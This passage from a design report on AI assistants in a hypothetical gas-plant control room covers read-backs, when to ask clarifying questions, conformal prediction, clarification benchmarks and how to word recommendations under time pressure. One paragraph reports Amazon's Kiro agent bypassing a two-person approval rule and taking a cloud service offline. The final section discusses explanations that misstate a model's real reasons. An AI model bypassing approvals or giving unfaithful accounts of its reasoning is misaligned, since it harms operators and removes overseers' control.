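Decades of use have also shown the method's limits. In a 1990s study of American control towers, Cardosi found errors in no more than 1% of read-backs, but controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. A later study of approach control, which counted differently, found errors in 6% of read-backs, and 92% of those errors went uncorrected. In October 2024 controllers at Islamabad cleared a Boeing 777 to land on runway 10R, and it landed on 10L. According to SKYbrary, the crew's read-backs had left out the runway or the type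 of approach, and nobody challenged the omissions. The tower controller reported noticing that the aircraft was out of line but did not intervene.

A perfect read-back can also hide a misunderstanding about an instruction's consequences, as happened near Cali with the deleted waypoints. A system that can work out those consequences should therefore state them when it reads back the instruction, as in "Closing 4A and 4B will raise the pressure in lines 1 to 3".

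No one should use a read-back to disguise a guess. SKYbrary's *Standard Phraseology* cites an investigation into a vehicle on a runway, which concluded that people who doubt a clearance must not read it back in the hope that the controller will correct it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that rates line 4 only slightly more likely than line 3 should ask the operator which one she means, because putting "Isolating line 4" above the steps would make the guess look settled.

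People sometimes don't ask for clarification because they fear being a nuisance. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a pilot who misses parts of clearances at large American airports but doesn't want to request a repeat because the controllers are so busy. This fear doesn't limit how often software asks questions, so its designers have to decide when a question is worth the interruption.

### When a question is worth asking

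The system should ask the operator to clarify when the probability that its best reading is wrong, multiplied by the harm from acting on a wrong reading, exceeds the harm from asking.

Suppose the assistant assigns probabilities of 0.80 to line 4, 0.15 to line 3 and 0.05 to line 2. The plant's engineers set the loss from isolating the wrong line at 100 and the loss from asking a question at 5, in arbitrary units because only the ratio matters. If the assistant chooses line 4, it has a 0.20 chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 0.20 × 100 = 20. That is four times the loss from asking, so it should ask. The break-even error probability is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%, so the assistant should skip the question only if it is more than 95% sure.

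If she had asked for a temperature chart, the loss from misreading her request might be only 6, because she would see the wrong chart and ask again. The expected loss would be 1.2, so the assistant should display a clearly labeled chart without interrupting her.

Stating the reading lowers the expected loss, because the operator may catch the error. If she notices a wrong heading four times out of five, the expected loss from isolating the wrong line falls from 20 to 4, slightly less than the loss from asking a question. If she notices it only half the time, the expected loss is 10 and the assistant should ask. The choice between stating and asking can therefore depend on how carefully people read headings, which engineers can find out only by testing operators.

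The loss from asking a question also depends on the situation. During a gas alarm, the operator has about 35 seconds for the assistant, and a question that takes ten of them might carry a loss of 30 instead of 5. If the other figures stayed the same, asking would then be worse than acting on the best reading and stating it. But an alarm may also increase the loss from a wrong isolation. If that loss reaches 300, the expected loss from acting is 60, and asking is the better choice again. The team has to estimate both losses for each situation. The estimates will be rough, but writing them down at least lets people dispute them.

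The assistant should treat two readings of a query as one if they lead to the same action. If "the east valve" could match two names that both refer to valve 4B, the assistant does not need to ask which one the operator meant.

Once asking is worthwhile, the system has to choose a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The total uncertainty across the three readings is 0.88 bits. "Is it line 2?" would remove 0.29 bits on average and "Is it line 4?" would remove 0.72. "Which line?" would remove all 0.88 and takes no longer to answer. The measure ignores consequences, so it can help choose between questions but can't replace the cost rule.

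All of these calculations assume that when the assistant gives a reading a probability of 0.80, that reading is correct about 80% of the time, which is often not true of language models.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a model's unreliable confidence scores into a short list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take spoken-style instructions. In their example, a person asks a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The method works like this:

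1. A language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, E, meaning "an option not listed here".
2. The model then picks a letter, as in a multiple-choice exam, and the software records the probability it gives to each. Scoring single letters avoids the distortion that comes from comparing sentences of different lengths.
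3. Beforehand, the researchers run the first two steps on calibration cases, for which they know the right answer. Each case gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model doubted the truth.
4. They sort the scores from smallest to largest. With N cases and a tolerated error rate of ε, they take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
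5. For a new instruction, the software keeps every option whose probability is at least one minus that score. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For the gas plant, suppose the team has 99 calibration queries and accepts a 10% error rate. They take the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.86, the assistant keeps readings with a probability of at least 0.14. It keeps line 4 (0.80) and line 3 (0.15) and drops line 2 (0.05). Since two readings remain, the assistant asks, "Line 4 or line 3?"

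Using the 90th score as the cutoff gives the list at least a 90% chance of including the right reading, provided the new query comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. In that case, the new query's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together, so it has at least a 90% chance of landing in the first 90.

This guarantee holds however bad the model's probabilities are, because a worse model leaves more options on the list, so the system asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it was strongly biased towards the letters D and E. It still met the 85% success target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

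The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so a team with an unlucky set of 99 cases may do worse than 90%. The researchers used 400 cases and a stricter threshold to be 99% confident that their set would deliver the promised rate. Labelling 400 single-step cases took them about an hour and a half. The guarantee also averages over queries, so if alarms are rare, an assistant could meet its target while getting half the requests made during alarms wrong. A team can calibrate separately for alarms if it has enough alarm queries.

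The guarantee no longer holds when new queries stop resembling the calibration set, for instance after the plant adds a fifth line or hires a crew with its own slang. It also depends on the person answering faithfully, the text given to the model including every relevant object, and the robot being able to carry out the chosen step. In the researchers' kitchen tests, the robot picked an acceptable plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The gas-plant assistant's text is incomplete whenever information it needs is recorded only in the permit system.

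Meeting the target can require many questions. In a food-sorting task with a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of trials, up from 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method that chose options by summing the model's raw probabilities asked at 72% of steps to reach the same planning accuracy. An operator supervising four gas lines wouldn't tolerate either rate.

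The method also doesn't account for how serious an error is. A 10% target is looser than the 5% break-even point calculated above, so for isolations the team should choose 5% or less and accept that the system will ask more questions. Even then, 5% is an average across queries, while the cost rule applies to each query separately. I expect most teams to need both, and to use the calibration data to check the probabilities that go into the cost rule.

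### Whether models notice ambiguity and ask well

Thresholds are useful only if the system can tell that a query is unclear. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 reports of real software faults. They had GPT-4o reduce each report to a vague summary, then had six models try to fix the faults under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user, who had the full report and answered only from it.

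When the instructions forced the models to ask, they performed up to 74% better than they did with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it achieved with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

In a second experiment, the models received either the full report or the summary at random and could choose whether to ask questions. The prompts ranged from neutral, which allowed questions if anything was unclear, to strong, which described asking as critical to success. In the table, "needless" is the share of full reports on which the model asked questions, and "missed" is the share of summaries on which it did not ask.

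| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The same sentence in the prompt made one model more discerning about when to ask, made another ask about nearly everything, and made a third almost stop asking. A supplier who has written "ask if unsure" into the prompt has therefore shown very little about what the system will do when it does not understand.

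The models' questions also differed. DeepSeek-V2's were often about technical details that a user would be unlikely to know, and Llama's were vague and drew vague answers. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 four, yet they obtained almost the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and limited their questions to what they couldn't find there. A control-room assistant should likewise check the valve readings before asking the operator about them.

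Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative than the simulated user in their study. Their summaries also removed more detail than people usually leave out, which probably made the gaps easier to notice than they would be in practice.

Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families on 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every model in four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its information and manages its tools, for 20,160 runs in total. On the ambiguous or incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. The rate varied more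 between harnesses than between models, so a buyer has to test the whole product rather than rely on results for the model alone.

The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when their instructions were complete and in 12.5% when the goal was missing. Nobody answered their questions, but the researchers estimated that full answers would have raised the success rate with the goal missing to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but obeyed the unstated rules in only 4.7%, and no run did both. Answering their questions would have raised success to just 3.2%, because they so seldom asked.

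That last test is harsh because it holds agents to rules nobody gave them. But it resembles the hazard at the gas plant when line 3 is already shut and the assistant lacks that information. The instruction "Isolate line 4" is clear, so neither the cost rule nor a conformal threshold would prompt a question. Connecting the assistant to the permit system would help more than teaching it to ask questions.

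Huang and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models, which did best in *Ambig-SWE*. In *ClarEval* (2026), another test of coding agents, GPT-5 Coder correctly asked about an unclear sort order, while weaker models asked about side issues first or made unsafe assumptions. Some current models can evidently ask good questions, at least on software tasks.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can recognise an ambiguous question to some extent when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Designers could try having the software prompt the model to judge whether each query is ambiguous before answering it. They would need to test this with the plant's own manuals loaded, because an assistant that asks for clarification sensibly without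 the manuals may stop asking once it can quote from them.

### How the four responses fail in use

Operators who are asked needless questions learn to dismiss all questions, much as Therac-25 operators learned to press "P" in response to its frequent malfunction messages. A test that includes only ambiguous queries cannot detect needless questions, because a system that questions everything would get full marks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by making only half of its tasks incomplete, for example by deleting "black" and "leather" from a shopping request. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly pairs tasks in which the agent should hold back with versions in which it should act. It also cites research on ten models that asked too rarely, and even more rarely as conversations grew longer. A test should therefore place some unclear queries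 late in an exchange.

When the assistant detects an active alarm or a half-entered command, it can delay a question that isn't urgent, such as how to label yesterday's log entry, until the alarm ends or the command is entered. For a question that can't wait, the designers must decide what the assistant does if the operator doesn't reply. Doing nothing is often the safe default, but it is dangerous if the question is about a leaking line. Handing the decision to a supervisor can also fail, because the supervisor may be busy with the same emergency, as Waymo's staff were during the San Francisco blackout.

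Misreadings made with high confidence are harder to handle because the system does not detect any uncertainty. The plant assistant might have assigned a probability of 0.98 to "running hot" meaning "running". A calibration set that includes the operators' shorthand will expose some of these errors in advance, and the "not listed here" option will catch a few more. The operator can catch the rest only if the system states how it interpreted her query and she reads that statement.

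The operator may soon stop reading the read-back. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without the scrutiny the check was meant to provide. After 200 correct read-backs, pressing "confirm" becomes routine. A team can slow this down by reserving confirmation for actions with serious consequences and by making the operator type the line number into a blank field. The team can also run occasional drills with deliberately wrong read-backs to measure how many she still catches. If she catches only one in two instead of four in five, the expected loss in the earlier example rises from 4 to 10, and the assistant should go back to asking.

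The system also has to be unable to skip an approval step. Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### Sample requirements

These requirements are for the gas plant, and their numbers are invented like the rest of the example.

1. **Stating the reading.** The assistant shall begin every reply about the state or isolation of a line with the line number and the valves covered. In drills that include deliberately wrong replies, operators shall catch at least 80% of the errors before acting.
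2. **Asking.** For any query that could lead to an isolation, the assistant shall ask a question unless the probability of a misreading is below 5%. Experienced operators shall sort 200 test queries into 100 ambiguous and 100 clear ones. In each of five runs, the assistant shall ask about at least 95 of the ambiguous queries and at most 10 of the clear ones.
3. **Asking during an alarm.** During a gas alarm, the assistant shall ask only questions whose answers could change which valves the operator closes. Each question shall offer at most two lines and "neither", and operators shall read and answer it within 10 seconds in at least 90% of trials.
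4. **Declining.** When the assistant cannot act on a query, it shall identify the words it did not hear, the term it does not know, or the action it cannot perform and the reason. In at least 90% of trials, operators shall correctly choose whether to repeat the query, reword it or do the job another way.
5. **Handing over.** If a question goes unanswered for 15 seconds during an alarm, or the same query fails twice, the assistant shall alert the shift supervisor, forward the query with the readings it considered, and display "Waiting for supervisor. No steps issued." The team shall test this with alarms on all four lines at once.

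## Specifying the explanation that comes with a recommended action

Even an assistant that never misreads a query can confuse an operator with the action it recommends. If the gas-plant screen shows only "Isolate line 4", she can't tell whether line 4 is leaking or a detector has failed. The team has to decide what else to display: which facts, whether to explain why another action would be worse, and how much doubt to express. It also has to decide when the message appears, how long it can be, and whether to use text, pictures or speech. The operator has only a few seconds to take all of this in, so if the team settles each point separately, she may not be able to read the message before she has to act.

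### What the message should contain

Many experiments on this question use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sorted what an operator might need to know about an automated agent into three levels adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

| Level | What it covers | At the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
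| 1 | The agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes | "Isolate line 4 to stop a leak" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Pressure falling, two of three gas detectors high" |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Lines 1 to 3 will probably stay below their limit" |

A designer can supply one level of this model without the others, whereas Endsley's levels build on each other because people can't understand what they haven't perceived. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasons for the action. They offer this as an example and did not test it.

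Chen and colleagues want operators to accept correct advice and override wrong advice with something better. The model isn't meant to make people trust a system more. If a system is unreliable, someone who sees more of its workings should trust it less. An assessor who measures only how often operators accept advice would count accepting wrong advice as a success.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant used three displays: one with basic information, one that added the agent's reasoning, and one that also added its uncertainty. The agent's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. According to figures quoted by the National Academies committee,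 adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Leaving out the reasoning to save time may therefore make operators substantially worse at judging when to follow the agent's advice.

The best-known experiment on the wording of such messages comes from driving. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator, where the car braked by itself for obstacles such as jaywalkers. One group heard a voice say how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), a second heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard no message.

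Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. If the groups were equal in size, this is a very large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Drivers who heard a reason also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues think that "Car is braking" alone led drivers to feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering.

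The result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The messages had a significant effect on only one of six driving measures, running off the road. "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence, so the claim that a reason improves driving depends on the comparison with the "Car is braking" group. The result is still useful for the gas plant because it suggests that announcing an action without a reason may be worse than announcing nothing.

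The paper also reports that drivers felt worst when they heard both parts, which has led designers to worry about long messages. But its numbers are inconsistent. Higher scores should indicate better moods, yet the group described as least positive scored 15.57 and the most positive scored 11.75. The paper also gives a p-value below 0.001, but the statistic it reports corresponds to about 0.02. This evidence is too weak to justify cutting a safety message to spare operators' feelings.

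Two other experiments seem to conflict on whether to tell the operator what to do or only what is happening. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information on the display improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) tested six visual explanations on 180 people online and found that descriptive explanations worked better than prescriptive ones. Basic information also helped performance most, while reasoning mainly raised trust, although a designer would hope for reasoning to improve performance more than trust. The tasks differed too much to say which result would hold in a control room. Displaying both the action and the readings behind it is probably safer, because the operator can check the action against the readings.

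### The action the operator expected

People who ask why a system recommends something usually have an alternative in mind. When the gas-plant operator asks "Why line 4?", she may mean "Why isolate it when I could lower the pressure?" The reply "Gas detected" doesn't help, because it is an equally good reason for either action. She needs a reason to prefer isolation, such as "Lowering pressure is too slow."

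Without such a fact, a correct action can look like a mistake. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to let a red car out. For 44 of them, an AI system took over the board, either on request or after a pause, and made several moves without explaining them. The moves were sound because a search program had found the shortest solution from the current position. Eight participants still questioned the system's usefulness, and some called its moves random or pointless. One wrote that it "would choose incorrect moves on purpose", and another couldn't always tell whether it was helping.

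The study quotes only that one participant as suspecting deliberate errors, so it can't show how common the suspicion is. Five participants said they wanted explanations, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether explanations would have helped. In the study, the AI system moved the vehicles itself, whereas the gas-plant operator can refuse to act on a recommendation. Her suspicion could do more damage by leading her to ignore good advice during a leak.

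One likely reason for the complaints is that the quickest way out of a jam often starts by moving a vehicle away from where the player wants it. A commentary could have named the vehicle this move would free. The same problem would arise at the plant if the assistant recommended closing a valve that the operator had opened a minute earlier. The message would have to mention what had changed since then.

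The team can make a good guess at which action the operator expected, though the assistant can't know for certain. The interviews for the question inventory will show which alternatives operators raise for each alarm. The written procedure prescribes a standard response, and a half-entered command on the console shows what the operator was about to do. If the recommendation matches all of these, the team can leave out the contrast with the expected action because it would add nothing.

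### How sure the system is

In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, telling people how uncertain the agent was increased their correct rejection of its advice by 14%, but their correct use of it by only 2%. The uncertainty information mainly helped people reject bad advice. A team that tests its messages only with good advice would see almost no benefit from this information and might remove it, even though it is the most protective part of the message.

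*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments in which operators trusted agents more as the display became more informative, but adding uncertainty information didn't increase trust further. For Chen and colleagues, what matters is whether people trust the agent when it deserves it, so by their standard this result isn't a reason for a supplier to leave uncertainty information out.

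Operators need time to use confidence information. The National Academies committee cites Selcon (1990), who found that decisions took longer when the displayed confidence levels were high, and Endsley and Kiris (1994), who found that decision time depended on how the display conveyed confidence. The second finding is more useful to designers because they can improve the wording or graphics.

When an operator has only a few seconds, naming the doubtful reading is probably better than giving a percentage. "Two of three gas detectors high" shows her that one detector disagrees, while "87% confident" gives her nothing to check. A percentage is more useful when she has time to compare several plans, provided the team has tested the system's percentages against past results.

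### Where the experiments disagree

In most of the experiments the National Academies committee reviewed, giving operators more information did not increase their workload, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to because there is more to read. Workload and response time did not rise with transparency in the study by Mercado and colleagues. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, where participants also managed uncrewed vehicles, more transparent displays led to faster and more accurate decisions, and participants reported less workload. However, the committee also cites Kunze and colleagues (2019), who found that uncertainty information helped people take over from an automated system but increased their workload.

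These results may depend on what people would have done without the information. Showing the pressure trend beside the recommendation saves work for an operator who would otherwise have searched three screens for it. An operator who would have accepted the advice without looking now has more to read, though the extra work may be worth doing. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so a team should measure workload with its own operators.

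Results on performance also conflict, and the type of automation may matter. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed what local automation, such as the controllers and interlocks on individual components, was doing. In the third, automation carried out the plant's operating procedures, and dedicated displays of its activity did not produce these benefits.

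An AI assistant that recommends the next step resembles the procedure automation more than an interlock, so its designers should give the worrying third result more weight than the reassuring first two. But the experiment behind the third result changed both the automation and the style of display. Crews may have gained nothing because the displays were poor, or because watching another agent work through a procedure is hard even with a good display.

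Results from experiments with ship navigators are also mixed. For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know to avoid collisions, then designed displays in workshops with five. In the final experiment, with 34 navigators, the transparency of an autonomous collision-avoidance system affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that extra layers of information did not improve awareness at every level. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen, but they also tended to become passive in their decisions. The information people ask for in a workshop may therefore lead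 them to think less when they use the system.

Time pressure limits the benefit further. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send. With 12 seconds, they judged the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved their accuracy but did not make up for having less time. A message that works when operators have 25 seconds may therefore fail when they have 12, so the team has to test it with the time operators would have in a real event.

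### When to give the reason

An explanation can change a decision only if the operator still has time to act on it. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) says that power-grid operators work with a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to have its effect. If an overloaded power line will disconnect automatically in ten minutes and a remedy takes six, the operator has four minutes to choose it. Any part of the explanation that she wouldn't read within those four minutes should go in a log.

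Airborne collision avoidance is an extreme case, because pilots have only seconds and the system gives them almost no reasons. TCAS, the system carried by both aircraft in the Überlingen collision, issues warnings in two stages. The first is a traffic advisory, in which a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the display shows where the other aircraft is and how far above or below. The pilots look for it and prepare, but don't manoeuvre on the advisory alone.

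If the danger grows, TCAS issues a command such as "Climb, climb", typically 10 to 15 seconds after the advisory. This leaves roughly 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, before the aircraft are closest. The display shows how fast to climb but not why TCAS chose a climb over a descent. Pilots should begin to respond within five seconds, or within two and a half if the command changes.

Pilots learn the reason in training. The two units coordinate their commands, so a pilot who does the opposite may fly into the other aircraft's path. Pilots also practise responding in simulators. Teaching the reason in advance works because it is nearly the same every time. The traffic advisory supplies the one fact that varies, the other aircraft's position, before the pilots have to act.

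The gas plant can copy the two stages, but its recommendation needs an explanation. When line 4's readings first look unusual, the assistant could display "Watch line 4: pressure falling" without recommending anything. If it later recommends isolating the line, the operator will already know part of the reason. She will still need the rest, because whether to isolate depends on that day's readings, which no instructor could teach her in advance. Often no recommendation will follow an early notice, so the team has to limit how many notices the assistant displays.

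The National Academies committee did not resolve the objection that people under pressure should get explanations before or after an event rather than during it. The findings on time pressure and passive navigators give it some support.

There is also evidence for explaining a decision aid before the task begins. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect aid in a simplified ship collision-avoidance task. They followed its advice more and performed better when the instructions beforehand explained which features of the situation it used. Operators don't have to read this kind of explanation during an emergency. However, following an imperfect aid more closely helps only while it is usually right, and operators can't tell from general instructions which recommendation is wrong.

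Explanations given after an action seem to build less trust than those given before it. DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* reports University of Michigan research in which a self-driving car's explanations built trust only if they came before the car acted. The debriefing is still worth keeping because its purpose is to correct the operator's mental model for next time. After a bad recommendation, it ought to lower her trust.

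The objection is strong only against long explanations. An operator given no reason must either follow the recommendation blindly or look for the reason herself, which takes longer than reading ten words. I think operators should learn in training how the assistant works and which source has priority. The readings behind a particular recommendation should appear with it, and the full account can wait until the event is over. When an update changes how the assistant works, the training must change too, and the National Academies committee points out that suppliers can make such updates remotely with little notice to operators.

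### Fitting the message into eight seconds

The gas alarm in the earlier example gave the operator 120 seconds before the plant shut down. Suppose a larger leak gives her only 60. The valves still take 40 seconds to close, so she must decide within 60 − 40 = 20 seconds of the alarm. For such events, the team has installed one emergency control per line, which she can reach and confirm in 8 seconds. She needs another 4 seconds to check one instrument.

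That leaves 20 − 8 − 4 = 8 seconds for reading. Adults silently read ordinary prose at about 4 words a second when nothing disturbs them, so she can read at most 8 × 4 = 32 words. An operator with an alarm sounding will probably read more slowly, and she has to notice the message first. At 3 words a second, the limit falls to 24 words.

Here is a poor version of the message:

> The monitoring model has detected an anomaly with 87% confidence, based on pressure, gas concentration, temperature, valve history and 11 other weighted features. All alternative actions scored lower. The operator should check conditions and consider isolating line 4.

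The explanation has 43 words and would take almost 11 seconds to read. After 8 seconds she would have reached "The operator" and still wouldn't know what the assistant was recommending. The list of features leaves out their values. "Lower scores" doesn't explain why lowering the pressure would be worse, and she couldn't tell from "verify conditions" which instrument to look at.

Telling operators to be cautious is probably useless as well. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever some participants' trust was inappropriate, the software prompted them to take their time and check the display carefully. These prompts did not make their use of the automated advice more accurate.

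A better version would be:

> Isolate line 4. It is probably leaking, because pressure is falling and two of the three gas detectors read high. Check flow meter 4 for further evidence. With line 4 isolated, lines 1 to 3 stay below their limit. Lowering the pressure instead would take too long.

This has 29 words and takes a little over 7 seconds to read. The action comes first, and the main reason ends at the thirteenth word, so she has both after about 3 seconds even if she stops there. The contrast comes last because she needs it least. If she reads only 3 words a second, she will finish the 24 words before the contrast in 8 seconds.

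Checking the flow meter would add little if the assistant had already used its reading, because a faulty meter would mislead both the assistant and the operator. The team should therefore choose an independent instrument for each recommendation and make sure the operator can find and read it within the 4 seconds.

Operators may also misread parts of the message, and only a test can show whether they do. One operator may take "probable" to mean 60% and another 95%. "Stay below limit" is a prediction, but a hurried reader could take it for a measurement of the current pressure. "Lines 1 to 3 will stay below limit" would fix that, and the team might well decide to add the extra word.

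### Text, pictures and speech

An operator who is looking elsewhere can still hear a spoken message, but listening is slower than reading. At about two and a half words a second, the assistant can speak only 20 words in 8 seconds, and the operator can't skip ahead or look back. The assistant could speak the first 13 words of the message and leave the rest on the screen.

Pictures can convey some facts faster than either. Chen and colleagues describe displays that use an icon's size and opacity to represent a vehicle's capabilities and its time to reach a target. On a diagram of the gas plant, the thickness of an arrow from line 4 to each of the other lines could show the expected rise in pressure. People interpret symbols much more efficiently when they already know them, so the team should use symbols from the plant's existing displays rather than invent new ones for emergencies.

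An explanation's wording can affect trust regardless of its content. The National Academies committee points out that an explanation in the familiar language of a job makes its source seem more credible. Operators need those terms to read quickly, but a language model can produce fluent control-room phrases for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one. The message therefore has to include readings that the operator can check for herself.

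In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose the level of transparency (how much the system shows them) did not make their use of automation more accurate than a fixed setting did. With a fixed display, the team can also test it once and know what everyone on shift will see.

Making people ask for help also has a drawback, because deciding when to ask takes attention. Luo and colleagues compared help that participants requested with a button and help that arrived after a period of inactivity they had set beforehand. Both groups made similar progress. The group whose help arrived automatically rated it as more useful, though the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The help consisted of puzzle moves, not explanations, but people have to decide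 when to ask for either. In an emergency, the short reason should appear without a request, with the pressure history and other details one click away.

### When another source disagrees

A recommendation is hardest to explain when it contradicts another source the operator has reason to trust. Suppose a separate pressure controller displays "Keep line 4 open" during the leak because closing the line will disturb the flow. The assistant's message gives a good reason to isolate the line, but no guidance on what to do about the controller's instruction. The operator may spend her 8 seconds comparing the two.

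The engineers have to settle the priority before such a conflict happens, as aviation now does for TCAS commands and controllers' instructions. Operators should learn the rule in training, and the message should remind them of it:

> Isolate line 4. It is probably leaking, because pressure is falling and two of three gas detectors are high. Ignore "Keep line 4 open" from the pressure controller, which has no gas readings. Check flow meter 4.

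At 31 words, the explanation just fits. It no longer includes the predicted pressures or the remark about lowering the pressure, because the operator now most needs to know why the two systems disagree. Knowing the reason also helps her understand the pressure controller, which will be useful the next time it contradicts a gas alarm.

A message can mention only conflicts that the assistant can detect. The permanent display should therefore list the sources the assistant can't read, such as the permit system, so that the operator knows where else to look for conflicts before an alarm leaves her no time to find out.

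### Sample requirements

These requirements cover the gas plant's isolation messages, and their numbers are invented.

1. Every recommendation to isolate a line shall begin with the action and the line number. The next sentence shall give the readings that most influenced the recommendation and any reading that contradicts it.
2. If the written procedure or a half-entered command points to a different action, the message shall state in at most six words why the assistant doesn't recommend that action.
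3. The assistant shall express doubt by identifying the conflicting or missing readings. It shall display a percentage only if past recommendations with that percentage were right at that rate, to within five percentage points.
4. When the operator has 20 seconds to decide, the message shall contain at most 32 words, with the action and main reason in the first 13. In simulated leaks, at least 18 of 20 operators shall read it, check the named instrument, and confirm or reject the action within that time.
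5. The assistant shall display an early notice, with no recommended action, when a line's readings first depart from their normal range. In ordinary running, it shall issue no more than two such notices per shift.
6. When the recommendation conflicts with an instruction from another source, the message shall name that source, state which instruction has priority under the plant's written rule, and give the reason in at most ten words. If no rule covers the conflict, the assistant shall display "Conflict: no recommendation" with both instructions and alert the shift supervisor. The separate safety system shall remain able to shut down the plant without waiting for a reply.
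7. Within an hour of each event, the assistant shall provide a full record of the readings, the alternatives it considered and the outcome. Operators shall review every recommendation that proved wrong, and shall receive training on any update that changes which readings the assistant uses before it goes into service.

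## Checking that the explanation is true of the system

The gas plant's 29-word message was short enough to read in time and gave the operator something to check, but it could still have misstated why the assistant made its recommendation. Suppose the assistant recommended isolating line 4 mainly because a crew had serviced its valves the week before, and most leaks in its training data had followed maintenance. A separate program then wrote the message, citing falling pressure and high gas readings because the plant's written procedure lists them as the reasons for isolating a line. Both readings were correct and the line was leaking, so the operator did the right thing, but she came away believing that the assistant responds to pressure and gas.

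A month later, line 2 begins to leak slowly. Nobody has serviced it for a year, so the assistant displays nothing. The operator notices a small drop in pressure but assumes it is harmless because the assistant shows nothing. The clear message she saw earlier gave her a false belief about what the assistant responds to. If she had never seen a reason, she would have been uncertain about this and might have looked into the drop herself.

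The message was accurate about line 4 but not faithful to the assistant. An explanation can also be faithful and accompany bad advice. If a broken detector reads high and the assistant recommends isolation for that reason, the message "Detector 2 reads high" gives the true reason for a mistaken recommendation, and the operator can check the detector.

Engineers have three main ways to produce an explanation, and each can mislead.

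| Source of the explanation | How it works | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, after the fact | Software changes the inputs and records how the output changes | Many extra runs of the model | Different methods give different reasons for the same output |
| The model's own words | A language model writes out its reasons | Little beyond the time to produce the text | The words may not match what produced the output |
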